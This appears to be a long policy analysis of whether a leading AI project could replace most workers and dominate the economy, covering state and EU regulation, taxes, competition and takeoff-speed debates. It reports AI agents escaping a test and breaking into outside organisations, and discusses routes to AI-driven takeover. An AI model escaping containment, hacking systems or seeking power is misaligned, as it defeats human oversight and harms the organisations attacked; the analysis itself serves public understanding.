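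The engineers a project depends on might use their leverage to get rich instead of stopping the project. Paying 1,000 of them $1 million each would cost $1 billion, about a fortieth of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its late-2026 rate. Each engineer would have a good reason to accept early, because the offer might disappear once the AI could do the work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. If a slump, a wave of strikes or a new law interrupted that progress, people would have more time to use the power they still had. Imas, too, expects political pressure to bring changes such as more social insurance or a public investment fund before AI could shrink the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't treat the loss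 of influence as inevitable either, but it argues that preventing it would take major research, regulation and international coordination.

Much therefore depends on whether people act while others still need their work. The dockworkers', actors' and writers' contracts all expire within five months of one another in 2030. If a project has crossed the threshold by then, the studios may be able to outlast a strike by writers or actors. The dockworkers could hold out longer, because replacing them would also require building and installing machines.

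## How governments could block or shape it

One person who refuses to deal with a project achieves little unless many others refuse too. A government can make them act together by giving every developer, power company or employer in its territory the same order. By December 2026, governments had set rules for several stages between training an AI system and replacing a worker with it. But they wrote most of these rules for other purposes, and a determined project could avoid many of them.

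### Rules for developers

The earliest place to act is during development, when a government can require audits or keep a finished system off the market.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the auditors check that they comply.

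The law also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, so a project couldn't avoid it by keeping its best system in-house. But a new, independent project with rich investors and no sales wouldn't face the audits until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The audits also have little to do with jobs, so a system could pass even if it replaced every office worker in the state. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause heavy property damage, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

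A project would find it hard to abandon Illinois and the two states with similar laws, California and New York, because the three make up about 40% of the US AI market, by lawmakers' estimate. It could instead ask the federal government to override the state laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

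The European Union can go further and remove a model from its market. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million.

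The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. A very profitable project might prefer to pay the fine. For example, a project with worldwide sales of $500 billion and $50 billion of profit in Europe would face a fine of at most $15 billion. Paying would cost it less than leaving Europe, unless the Commission fined it again.

The Commission would also need legal grounds. It can act when a developer neglects its duties under the Act, or when a model poses a "systemic risk". The Act's definition covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", but doesn't mention job losses, so the Commission might have to persuade a court that mass unemployment qualifies.

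It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a system that a project never sells. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. According to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out and affects the European market. If so, the Act might not cover a project that used its system only for research in an American laboratory, as long as nothing escaped.

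### Electricity and building permits

A project can hide its software much more easily than it can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Texas showed in 2026 how quickly a government can take advantage of the fact that large data centres are hard to hide.

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the state's power grid. The same day, ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt the data centres' permits.

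The agency began issuing permits again on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. On 28 November there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Its reports were due on 10 December, and state officials planned to discuss them a week later.

A long freeze could seriously limit a project's growth. A project would need about 70 gigawatts to replace 300 million people, according to the estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. Record demand on the whole Texas grid is just over 90 gigawatts. Companies had asked to connect projects that would use 474 gigawatts, but ERCOT, the grid operator, put only projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category, and the state's chief utility regulator expects that much of the rest will never be built.

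The pause could delay about 300 large data centres, but it didn't cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) found that the data centres being built had their own power supply and a customer. Chevron, for instance, is building a power plant for Microsoft that doesn't use the grid. A state can also refuse permits for private power stations, but a project could then build in another state or country.

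A freeze on new sites would also leave existing ones running, so it would do little against a project that had gathered enough chips before anyone noticed what its system could do.

Governments can restrict chip sales. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which slows foreign projects. Stopping an American project from buying chips at home would require a different rule, which would hurt American chipmakers.

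### Work that only people may do

Licensing laws can keep an AI out of an occupation no matter how good it is. California has passed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The state has also banned lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

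Illinois has had a stricter rule for therapy since August 2025. Companies can't offer AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they can't let it treat clients or make treatment decisions. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

These laws create the kind of bottleneck that could hold back the rest of the economy, but its severity depends on how much work the person has to do. Suppose 12 doctors each see 20 patients a day. If AI does the examinations and a doctor needs only two minutes to approve each result, one doctor can approve all 240 in an eight-hour day. The clinic can then obey the law with 11 fewer doctors. If the law required a doctor to spend ten minutes with each patient, the clinic would need five doctors.

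A project could also sell much the same service under another name. Illinois bans AI therapists, but someone there can still talk to a general chatbot about a divorce, as long as the company doesn't present it as therapy. A regulator could widen the ban, but would then have to decide which private conversations count as treatment.

Professional bodies have a strong interest in defending these laws because their members' incomes depend on them. But the pressure to repeal the laws would grow if AI became clearly better than people. Patients waiting a month for a doctor might resent a law that kept them from using a cheaper and more accurate AI.

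### Dismissing people

Employment law applies later, when an employer wants to dismiss someone. California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, restricts the use of AI to make firing decisions, but doesn't address dismissing workers because AI can replace them. From July 2027, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person has to confirm the decision with supporting evidence, such as a personnel file.

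National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", which gives employers some room. But a manager who decides to replace 500 clerks with AI doesn't need that room, because he made the decision himself.

Another new California law, SB 951, requires some employers to report when they replace workers with technology. From January 2027, if AI is a main cause of a mass layoff that requires notice, the employer must list the jobs and the work it is automating. The notice must state at the top, "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* explains that some employers that stop hiring because of technology must also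 report it. These notices could help a government see mass replacement coming, but they don't prevent it.

Chinese courts have given workers more protection. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a company in Hangzhou and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. After AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan.

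Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The company argued that AI had caused such a change. The court disagreed, because the term normally refers to events such as a merger or relocation. It also found the pay cut unreasonable and ruled the dismissal unlawful. In an earlier Beijing case, an arbitration panel reasoned that a company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risk of that choice to its employee.

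In practice, these rulings make replacement more expensive but don't stop it. Zhou's dispute was over compensation. The company offered him about 12 months' pay, which it would recover in about a year if the AI cost almost nothing to run. Even if it had to pay him double, recovering the money would take just over two years.

Employers can also reduce their staff without dismissing anyone. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year and it hires nobody, half of them will be gone in a little over four years. A project that runs its own firms can move even faster, because it has no clerks to dismiss. It can take customers from companies that employ clerks, and those companies may then be able to cite real business difficulties when they lay people off.

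In October 2026, China's government issued guidelines that address some of these gaps. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, reports that the guidelines encourage companies to set an "unemployment buffer period" before they introduce AI on a large scale, during which they would warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other work. The guidelines also call for caution in industries that employ many people and for assessments of how some AI projects will affect jobs. But they mostly encourage companies to act and don't give workers new rights.

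### Competition law and state ownership

If a project had already become dominant, a government could use competition law against it. In the United States, a monopoly isn't illegal if the company won it with a better product. The project could therefore legally charge slightly less than the cost of human labour and keep the profit. It would break the law if it protected its position unfairly, for example by forbidding customers to use a rival's AI.

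A court could then order the project to supply everyone on equal terms. Such an order would have stopped OpenAI from threatening to cut off Cursor. But the order would be hard to enforce if the project secretly made the service worse.

A court could also break the project up. In one way this would be easier than breaking up an oil company, because every successor could have a full copy of the AI, while only one can own a given refinery. The successors would then compete and pass most of the savings on to customers. The court would still have to divide the chips and staff, and trust each new company to keep the system secure.

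State ownership would give the public the profits directly. Even governments that favour private business sometimes buy into companies they consider strategic, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Taking over a project completely would remove its private owners, but it could concentrate power even more, because the system would then belong to a government that also controls the army and the police.

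A project that expected a government takeover might copy its model to a friendlier country. Copying could take only hours, but the model would be of little use without enough chips there to run it.

### Taxing or owning part of the gains

A government may decide to allow automation and take a share of the proceeds. It would have a financial reason to do this, because most countries tax work heavily.

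Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and brings in $15,000 in taxes. Her employer replaces her with AI that costs $20,000 a year, so the employer's profit rises by $40,000. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the government collects $8,400 of this. If half of what the employer pays for the AI is profit for the AI project, the government collects another $2,100. The government now collects $10,500 in total, which is $4,500 less than before. The loss would be greater if the project moved its profits to a country with lower taxes, or if competition forced the employer to pass its savings on to customers.

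The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. Taxing them more equally would reduce the incentive to automate.

A tax on each automated job, the one remedy that worked in *The AI Layoff Trap*, would go further, but it is hard to collect from a new firm that never employed anyone. A tax on compute would avoid this problem, since chips are easier to count than missing workers. On Epoch AI's figures, one chip could do the work of about 6.5 people. To make up the $4,500 lost on each of them, the tax would need to be about $29,000 per chip each year, roughly the price of the chip. The project could afford that, because those workers would together have earned $390,000. But the tax would also fall on chips that researchers use to look for new drugs, and it would encourage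 developers to build abroad.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a much smaller tax of about 3% of the revenue from people's use of AI models. In the example, this would raise $600 per replaced worker.

Public wealth funds give people a share of ownership instead. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2021, Altman proposed taxing large American companies 2.5% of their value each year, paid in shares to a national fund. After ten years, the fund would own about 22% of each company. A fund started ten years before a project crossed the threshold would own a large part of it, while one started afterwards might take too long to give the public any influence.

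The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract rather than a tax. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. If the company promised 20% of profits above $1 trillion (about 1% of world output), a project that made $3 trillion in profit would give away $400 billion, or about $50 for every person on Earth.

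A company might sign such a clause because it costs nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily rich. By then, however, the company might be strong enough to change the terms. A company can also drop a promise about future profits before any payment is due. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, long before anyone had reached it, and gave the non-profit a valuable stake of about 26% instead.

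| Measure | Law or proposal | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automated jobs | Proposal, although South Korea cut a tax break for automation in 2017 | US senator Bernie Sanders and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates |
| Tax on AI sales | Proposal | Amodei |
| Public wealth fund | Law in Alaska for oil, proposal for AI | Altman |
| Windfall Clause | Proposal for a voluntary contract | O'Keefe and colleagues |

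China's October guidelines also call for changing how income is distributed so that workers benefit from AI. Sharing the gains is therefore official policy there, but only in general terms.

### Whether the law would be fast enough

A government that wants to stop a project has to act before the project becomes too powerful. Recent cases suggest that officials can act within a day when they already have the authority, but that new laws take years.

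| Action | Start | When it took or takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas pause on grid connections | Governor's order, August 2026 | August 2026 | Same day |
| Hangzhou ruling on dismissal | Company's lawsuit, August 2025 | Appeal ruling published in April 2026 | 8 months |
| Illinois audits | Governor's signature, July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months |
| California limits on firing by AI | Veto of the first version, October 2025 | July 2027 | Almost 21 months |
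| US case against Google over online search | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Court's remedies, September 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| EU power to withdraw AI models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2026 | More than 5 years |

California's delay came partly from disagreement over how far the rules should go. Governor Gavin Newsom called the first version "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*), and the legislature took another year to pass a narrower one.

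In the Google case, the judge found in 2024 that the company had illegally protected its search monopoly. By the time he chose the remedies a year later, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and this was one reason he didn't make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Even existing powers can work slowly when officials don't know the facts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. On 6 November, the EU sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said Brussels still didn't have an overall picture of the incidents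 and had learned of some of them from the press.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, three months after the Commission's first requests, although the companies had mostly disclosed the incidents themselves. A formal investigation could begin in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a French news report. The Commission would probably need longer to investigate a project that was trying to hide something.

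If a project's lead over its rivals lasted only six months, nearly every rule in the table would come too late to affect it. But turning a lead in software into control of the economy could take much longer. A project might need about eight years to replace most of the world's workers, even if its stock of chips doubled every year. Governments could pass and enforce several laws in that time. They would have much less time if the AI quickly became more efficient, or if the project could gain power without doing most of the world's work, for instance by controlling a country's computer networks.

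Governments could save time by passing laws that apply automatically once a project reaches a certain size. Illinois already does this with thresholds for computing and revenue. A tax on very large AI profits could work the same way, so that legislators wouldn't have to agree on it while the project was using its new wealth to lobby them.

### Whether governments would want to stop it

Speed matters only if governments want to act, and they have good reasons to stop a project that could replace most workers. Unemployed people vote, and they pay less tax. A government might also fear a company that could buy much of the country or cut off services the country depends on.

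Texas offers some evidence that voters can change a government's position. Governor Abbott had welcomed AI companies, but he paused their data centres three months before an election. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt them until the state passed stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office in January 2027. Many issues affect an election, so his loss is weak evidence that data centres decided the result. Opponents also worried mainly about water, noise and electricity bills, not about AI taking their jobs.

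The same state also shows why officials might help a project. Kern reports that the software company Oracle claims Abilene will collect about $30 million a year in tax from a single data-centre campus. The city's sales-tax revenue was already 34% higher than a year earlier. But rents rose by nearly 50%, and estimates of permanent jobs range from 100 to 1,000. Landowners and city officials may therefore welcome a project that many tenants oppose.

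AI companies can use their money to influence politicians. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from the absence of rules. But companies don't all lobby for the same thing. Anthropic supported the Illinois law, while TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected to its audits. A leading project might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

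Rivalry between countries gives governments another reason to help. If officials believe that a foreign project will soon have a system that could win a war, they may think it riskier to stop their own country's project than to let it grow. China's leaders are trying both to protect workers and to speed up automation. According to Xinhua, officials expect more than 90% of people and organisations to use new AI devices and agents by 2030, while courts rule against companies that dismiss workers because of AI.

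Judging by its position in 2026, the US government seems unlikely to block such a project early. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the agreement is "morally binding" and makes the companies responsible for the safety of their own AI. It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

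This also makes it harder for other governments to act. Trump has often accused the EU of targeting American technology companies, so a European ban on an American project could start a trade dispute. If Europe went ahead, European firms would have to compete with foreign firms that used the system, and would probably lobby to end the ban.

But the accord is weaker evidence about what the US government would do if one company were about to dominate the economy. Its six signatories compete with one another, and none of them yet has that kind of power. A president who doesn't want to slow AI down might still refuse to let a private company become more powerful than his government. He could leave the system running and demand a share of the company, a say in who may use it, or control of its military uses. The project might then keep growing, but its owners would no longer have full control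 of it.

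## What changes when rivals are almost as good

Even if no government steps in, a project can lose most of its gains to a rival that sells nearly the same thing. The rival's AI can't do every job by itself, but people can do the parts it can't. Customers will then pay the leader no more than the rival's AI and those people would cost together.

### How a rival limits the price

Suppose a person costs $50 an hour, and either project's AI costs $1 for the same amount of work. The leader's AI can do the whole job, so without a rival the leader could charge almost $50 and keep a margin of about $49. Now suppose a rival's AI does 95% of the job and people do the other 5%. The rival's cost is

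0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $50 = $3.45

If the rival sells at cost, the leader can't charge more than $3.45, and its margin falls from $49 to $2.45. If the rival needs people for 40% of the work, its cost is $20.60 and the leader's margin is $19.60. In general, when both AIs cost the same to run,

leader's margin = share of the work the rival leaves to people × (cost of a person − cost of the AI)

A rival that can do 95% of the work therefore takes away 95% of the leader's rent. The table applies this to a project that can replace 11 million people, the rough estimate for OpenAI in 2026, assuming each person works 2,000 hours a year.

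| Share of the work the rival leaves to people | Rival's cost per hour | Leader's margin per hour | Leader's rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $3.45 | $2.45 | $54 billion |
| 20% | $10.80 | $9.80 | $216 billion |
| 40% | $20.60 | $19.60 | $431 billion |
| 100% (no useful rival) | $50.00 | $49.00 | $1.1 trillion |

The leader's advantage could be smaller than this if its better system costs more to run. If that system costs $5 an hour and the rival's costs $1, the leader can undercut the rival only where the rival needs people for more than about 8% of the work. The leader's own success could also help its rivals by making people cheaper to hire. Suppose both systems cost $1 an hour, and so many people lose their jobs that the cost of a person falls from $50 an hour to $20. A rival that needs people for 40% of the work then has a cost of $8.60 an hour, and the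 leader's margin shrinks from $19.60 to $7.60.

The leader could also do better than this, because people often can't fill the rival's gaps as easily as the example assumes. If an AI defends a bank's computers against an attack that lasts two seconds, nobody has time to step in for the 5% of cases the AI can't handle. People also slow the work down, so a customer in a hurry may pay extra for a system that doesn't need them.

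Filling the gaps in a rival's AI costs more when nobody knows where they are. Suppose the AI still does 95% of the job, but someone has to check all its work to find the other 5%, and checking takes 30% as long as doing the job by hand. The checks add $15 an hour and raise the rival's cost to $18.45. If the leader's work needs no checks, its margin is $17.45, almost as much as if the rival needed people for 40% of the work. A lead in reliability could therefore be worth much more than a similar lead in the number of tasks an AI can do.

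### Whether a near miss comes first

In the takeover argument, one project crosses the threshold while people still do most of the work. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that the economy will already have changed by then. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would still be extremely useful.

Christiano's argument rests partly on what investors would do. Suppose a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion six months earlier to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of huge profits.

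Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If he's right, growth would reach about 19% a year, the rate that doubles output in four years, before it reached 100%, and rivals would have time to build their own systems. He gives about a one-in-three chance to a much faster change.

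AI Impacts also argues that a project with one excellent AI would not gain a sudden advantage just because it can quickly run many copies. Any software can be copied quickly. A company that writes a better music player can put it on millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, and people who already have a decent player are in no hurry to switch.

An employer might treat the first AI past the threshold in the same way. If a system just short of the threshold and a few people already do the employer's clerical work for $3.45 an hour, switching to the leading AI saves at most $2.45 an hour, and some employers wouldn't reorganise their offices again for that.

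Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse system usually comes first, but he doesn't think the earlier system has to be nearly as useful as the later one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about Christiano's essay, he asks for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value. He adds that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't just slower aeroplanes.

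Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. When the AI reaches 200, a rival one year behind has an IQ of 66 and almost nothing to sell.

Yudkowsky also objects that "before" could mean five years or five days. If a slightly weaker system arrives only a week before the leader's, nobody has time to build a business on it. Even one that arrives years earlier may not change the economy, because laws and slow institutions could keep it out of use. He doubts, for example, that perfect machine translation would do much for trade, since language is only one of the barriers.

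This last objection also applies to the leader. A law that bars a system that falls just short from treating patients would normally bar a better one too. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to find ways around such barriers, but doing so takes more than being good at every job. He also expects such an AI to kill everyone rather than give its owner a profitable monopoly.

Two of Yudkowsky's examples, Amazon and Bitcoin, benefit from already having many users, so their success doesn't show that slightly worse designs were useless. His aeroplane example is better, because passengers can't make up for a machine that fails to take off. But if an AI drafts a contract and misses an unusual clause, a lawyer can add it. Christiano's argument therefore seems stronger for office work, where companies already sell imperfect AI to customers who correct its mistakes, and Yudkowsky's for work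 where an AI is worth little until it can do the whole job alone.

### How far behind rivals are

No AI company has recently stayed ahead for long on general tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

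These figures are about models, and a company can keep its lead by replacing its own best model with a better one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, and its o1 took over in December. Google overtook OpenAI at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI had led for more than six months with two models. Google then led for only 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it.

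The leading companies are also close together. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark amounts to less than three months of progress. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores.

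Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed models on each day from January to late May 2026. On average, the open-weight model was four months behind, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed model isn't clearly better, allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

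*How far behind are open models* uses a different method. For each of 17 tests, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. The paper finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones.

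| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, if the closed model isn't clearly better | 4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, if the open-weight model has to score higher | 6 months |
| Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some developers of open-weight models train for the public tests, so the private results are probably closer to what customers experience. But the private results may exaggerate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse. Some closed models may also have had access to the questions.

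The lag also varies by skill. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Even an accurate lag in months can be misleading, because it measures how long an open-weight model took to match an older closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A customer comparing the models available that day would have seen a nine-point difference.

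The price depends mostly on how much of a job the rival leaves to people, which none of these figures measures. OpenAI's results on GDPval, the test of office tasks, allow a rough guess. GPT-5.5 scored 4.6 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If people who cost $50 an hour did the tasks that each model failed, GPT-5.5 would save a customer about $2.25 more than its rival for each hour of work. OpenAI could charge at most about that much more, if both models' work needs the same amount of checking.

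On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. But by the same calculation, its work would be worth less than $5 more per hour, because both models still fail most projects. The leader could charge much more if it crossed the threshold while its rivals still failed most projects.

The leader's rent also depends on how long it stays ahead. The leader earns about $216 billion if it replaces 11 million people, its rival needs people for 40% of the work, and the rival catches up after six months. That is an enormous sum for a company, but only about 0.2% of annual world output. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company with a small lead finds it hard to keep a market advantage unless it keeps improving its model or offers something else, such as better integration with customers'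 software.

### Whether AI research by AI would widen the lead

If AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could matter much more. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate. The rival's system might then leave 40% of the work to people instead of 5%.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar argument to claim that one project could gain the power to take over the world even if AI improved without sudden jumps. He starts from Christiano's expectation that the transition will resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a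 lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

A project could build such a lead even if its rivals together invented more. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the leader stays ahead by keeping more secrets than any other project. He argues that leaks wouldn't become 100 times as common just because research was 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb.

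Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain this power at 30% or more, though he wasn't very confident. He later found a serious mistake in his argument. A lead measured in ideas can grow while the same lead measured in time shrinks.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival finds 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the leader a head start of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the rival lacks.

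*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which Kokotajlo explains the mistake, compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a ramp. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the lead stays at three seconds. This represents the case where each project uses only its own ideas. If 90% of the ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

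The leader's rent depends on how far ahead it is in time, because it can charge extra only until its rival also crosses the threshold. After that, both can do every job, and the leader's further ideas don't let it charge more for ordinary labour. If most research is public, faster progress could therefore shorten the time the leader has to charge extra. If most research is secret, faster progress may leave the leader just as much time and give it a much better product.

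Recent data provide weak evidence that faster progress doesn't always shorten the leader's lead. Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for models without reasoning, yet the lag of open-weight models has grown slightly, from three months to four. The evidence is weak because the change is small and AI doesn't yet do most AI research.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company could gain enough power to take over if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He thinks it might gain control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, rather than by defeating it in a war. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

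This route to power avoids the limit on what the leader can charge, since a project that uses its AI to persuade politicians doesn't have to sell it. But the project needs another source of money until it succeeds. Kokotajlo points out that investors and parent companies have supported AI projects through years of losses. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, was losing about a billion dollars a year when he wrote.

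### Keeping the best system from rivals

A project can also lengthen its lead by keeping its best system to itself or letting only a few customers use it. Rivals then can't buy access, study the system's behavior or train their own models on its answers (distillation).

Anthropic did this for a time in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Before the public release, only partners in Project Glasswing could use it to find and fix bugs, according to Epoch AI. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests Mythos helped, although organisations may also have searched harder once they knew what AI could find.

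The case shows how a few organisations can benefit from a system before everyone else can buy it, but it doesn't show that the restricted release prolonged Anthropic's lead. Restricting a release also means fewer paying customers, so it makes the most sense when a few customers will pay a lot, or when the developer thinks a wide release would be dangerous.

Unreleased systems make it hard to judge how far ahead the leader is. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because the leading companies don't always release their best models. Its data include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which was unreleased in May 2026 and had no overall score. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be an unreleased research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. If he is right, the close race between public models is poor evidence of how close the projects are.

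### Control of compute

A rival limits the leader's price only if it can serve enough customers. Suppose 100 employers each want an hour of work, and the rival charges $3.45 but has enough compute for only 30 of them. The leader could match that price and serve all 100 for a total profit of $245. If it instead charged almost $50, the rival would serve 30 employers and the leader would make a profit of about $3,430 on the other 70. The leader would therefore choose the higher price, even though the rival's AI is nearly as good.

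A project with most of the world's chips could earn a large economic rent even if its system were only slightly better than its rivals'. Zvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI someone can run becomes a main source of economic power, as labour is today. But in 2025, even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were far from controlling the chip supply.

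A general shortage of compute would help rivals as well as the leader. If together they could serve only 60 of the 100 employers, each could charge far more than its costs. Some of the gains would go to chipmakers and data centre owners, who could raise their own prices. Several groups of companies would become very rich, but no single project would be in control.

### Mergers and price agreements

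The leader could also buy its rival. In the example of 11 million workers, removing a rival that leaves only 5% of the work to people would raise the leader's rent from $54 billion to $1.1 trillion a year. The leader could offer an enormous price, though the rival's owners would know how much their company was worth to the leader. A competition authority might also block the deal.

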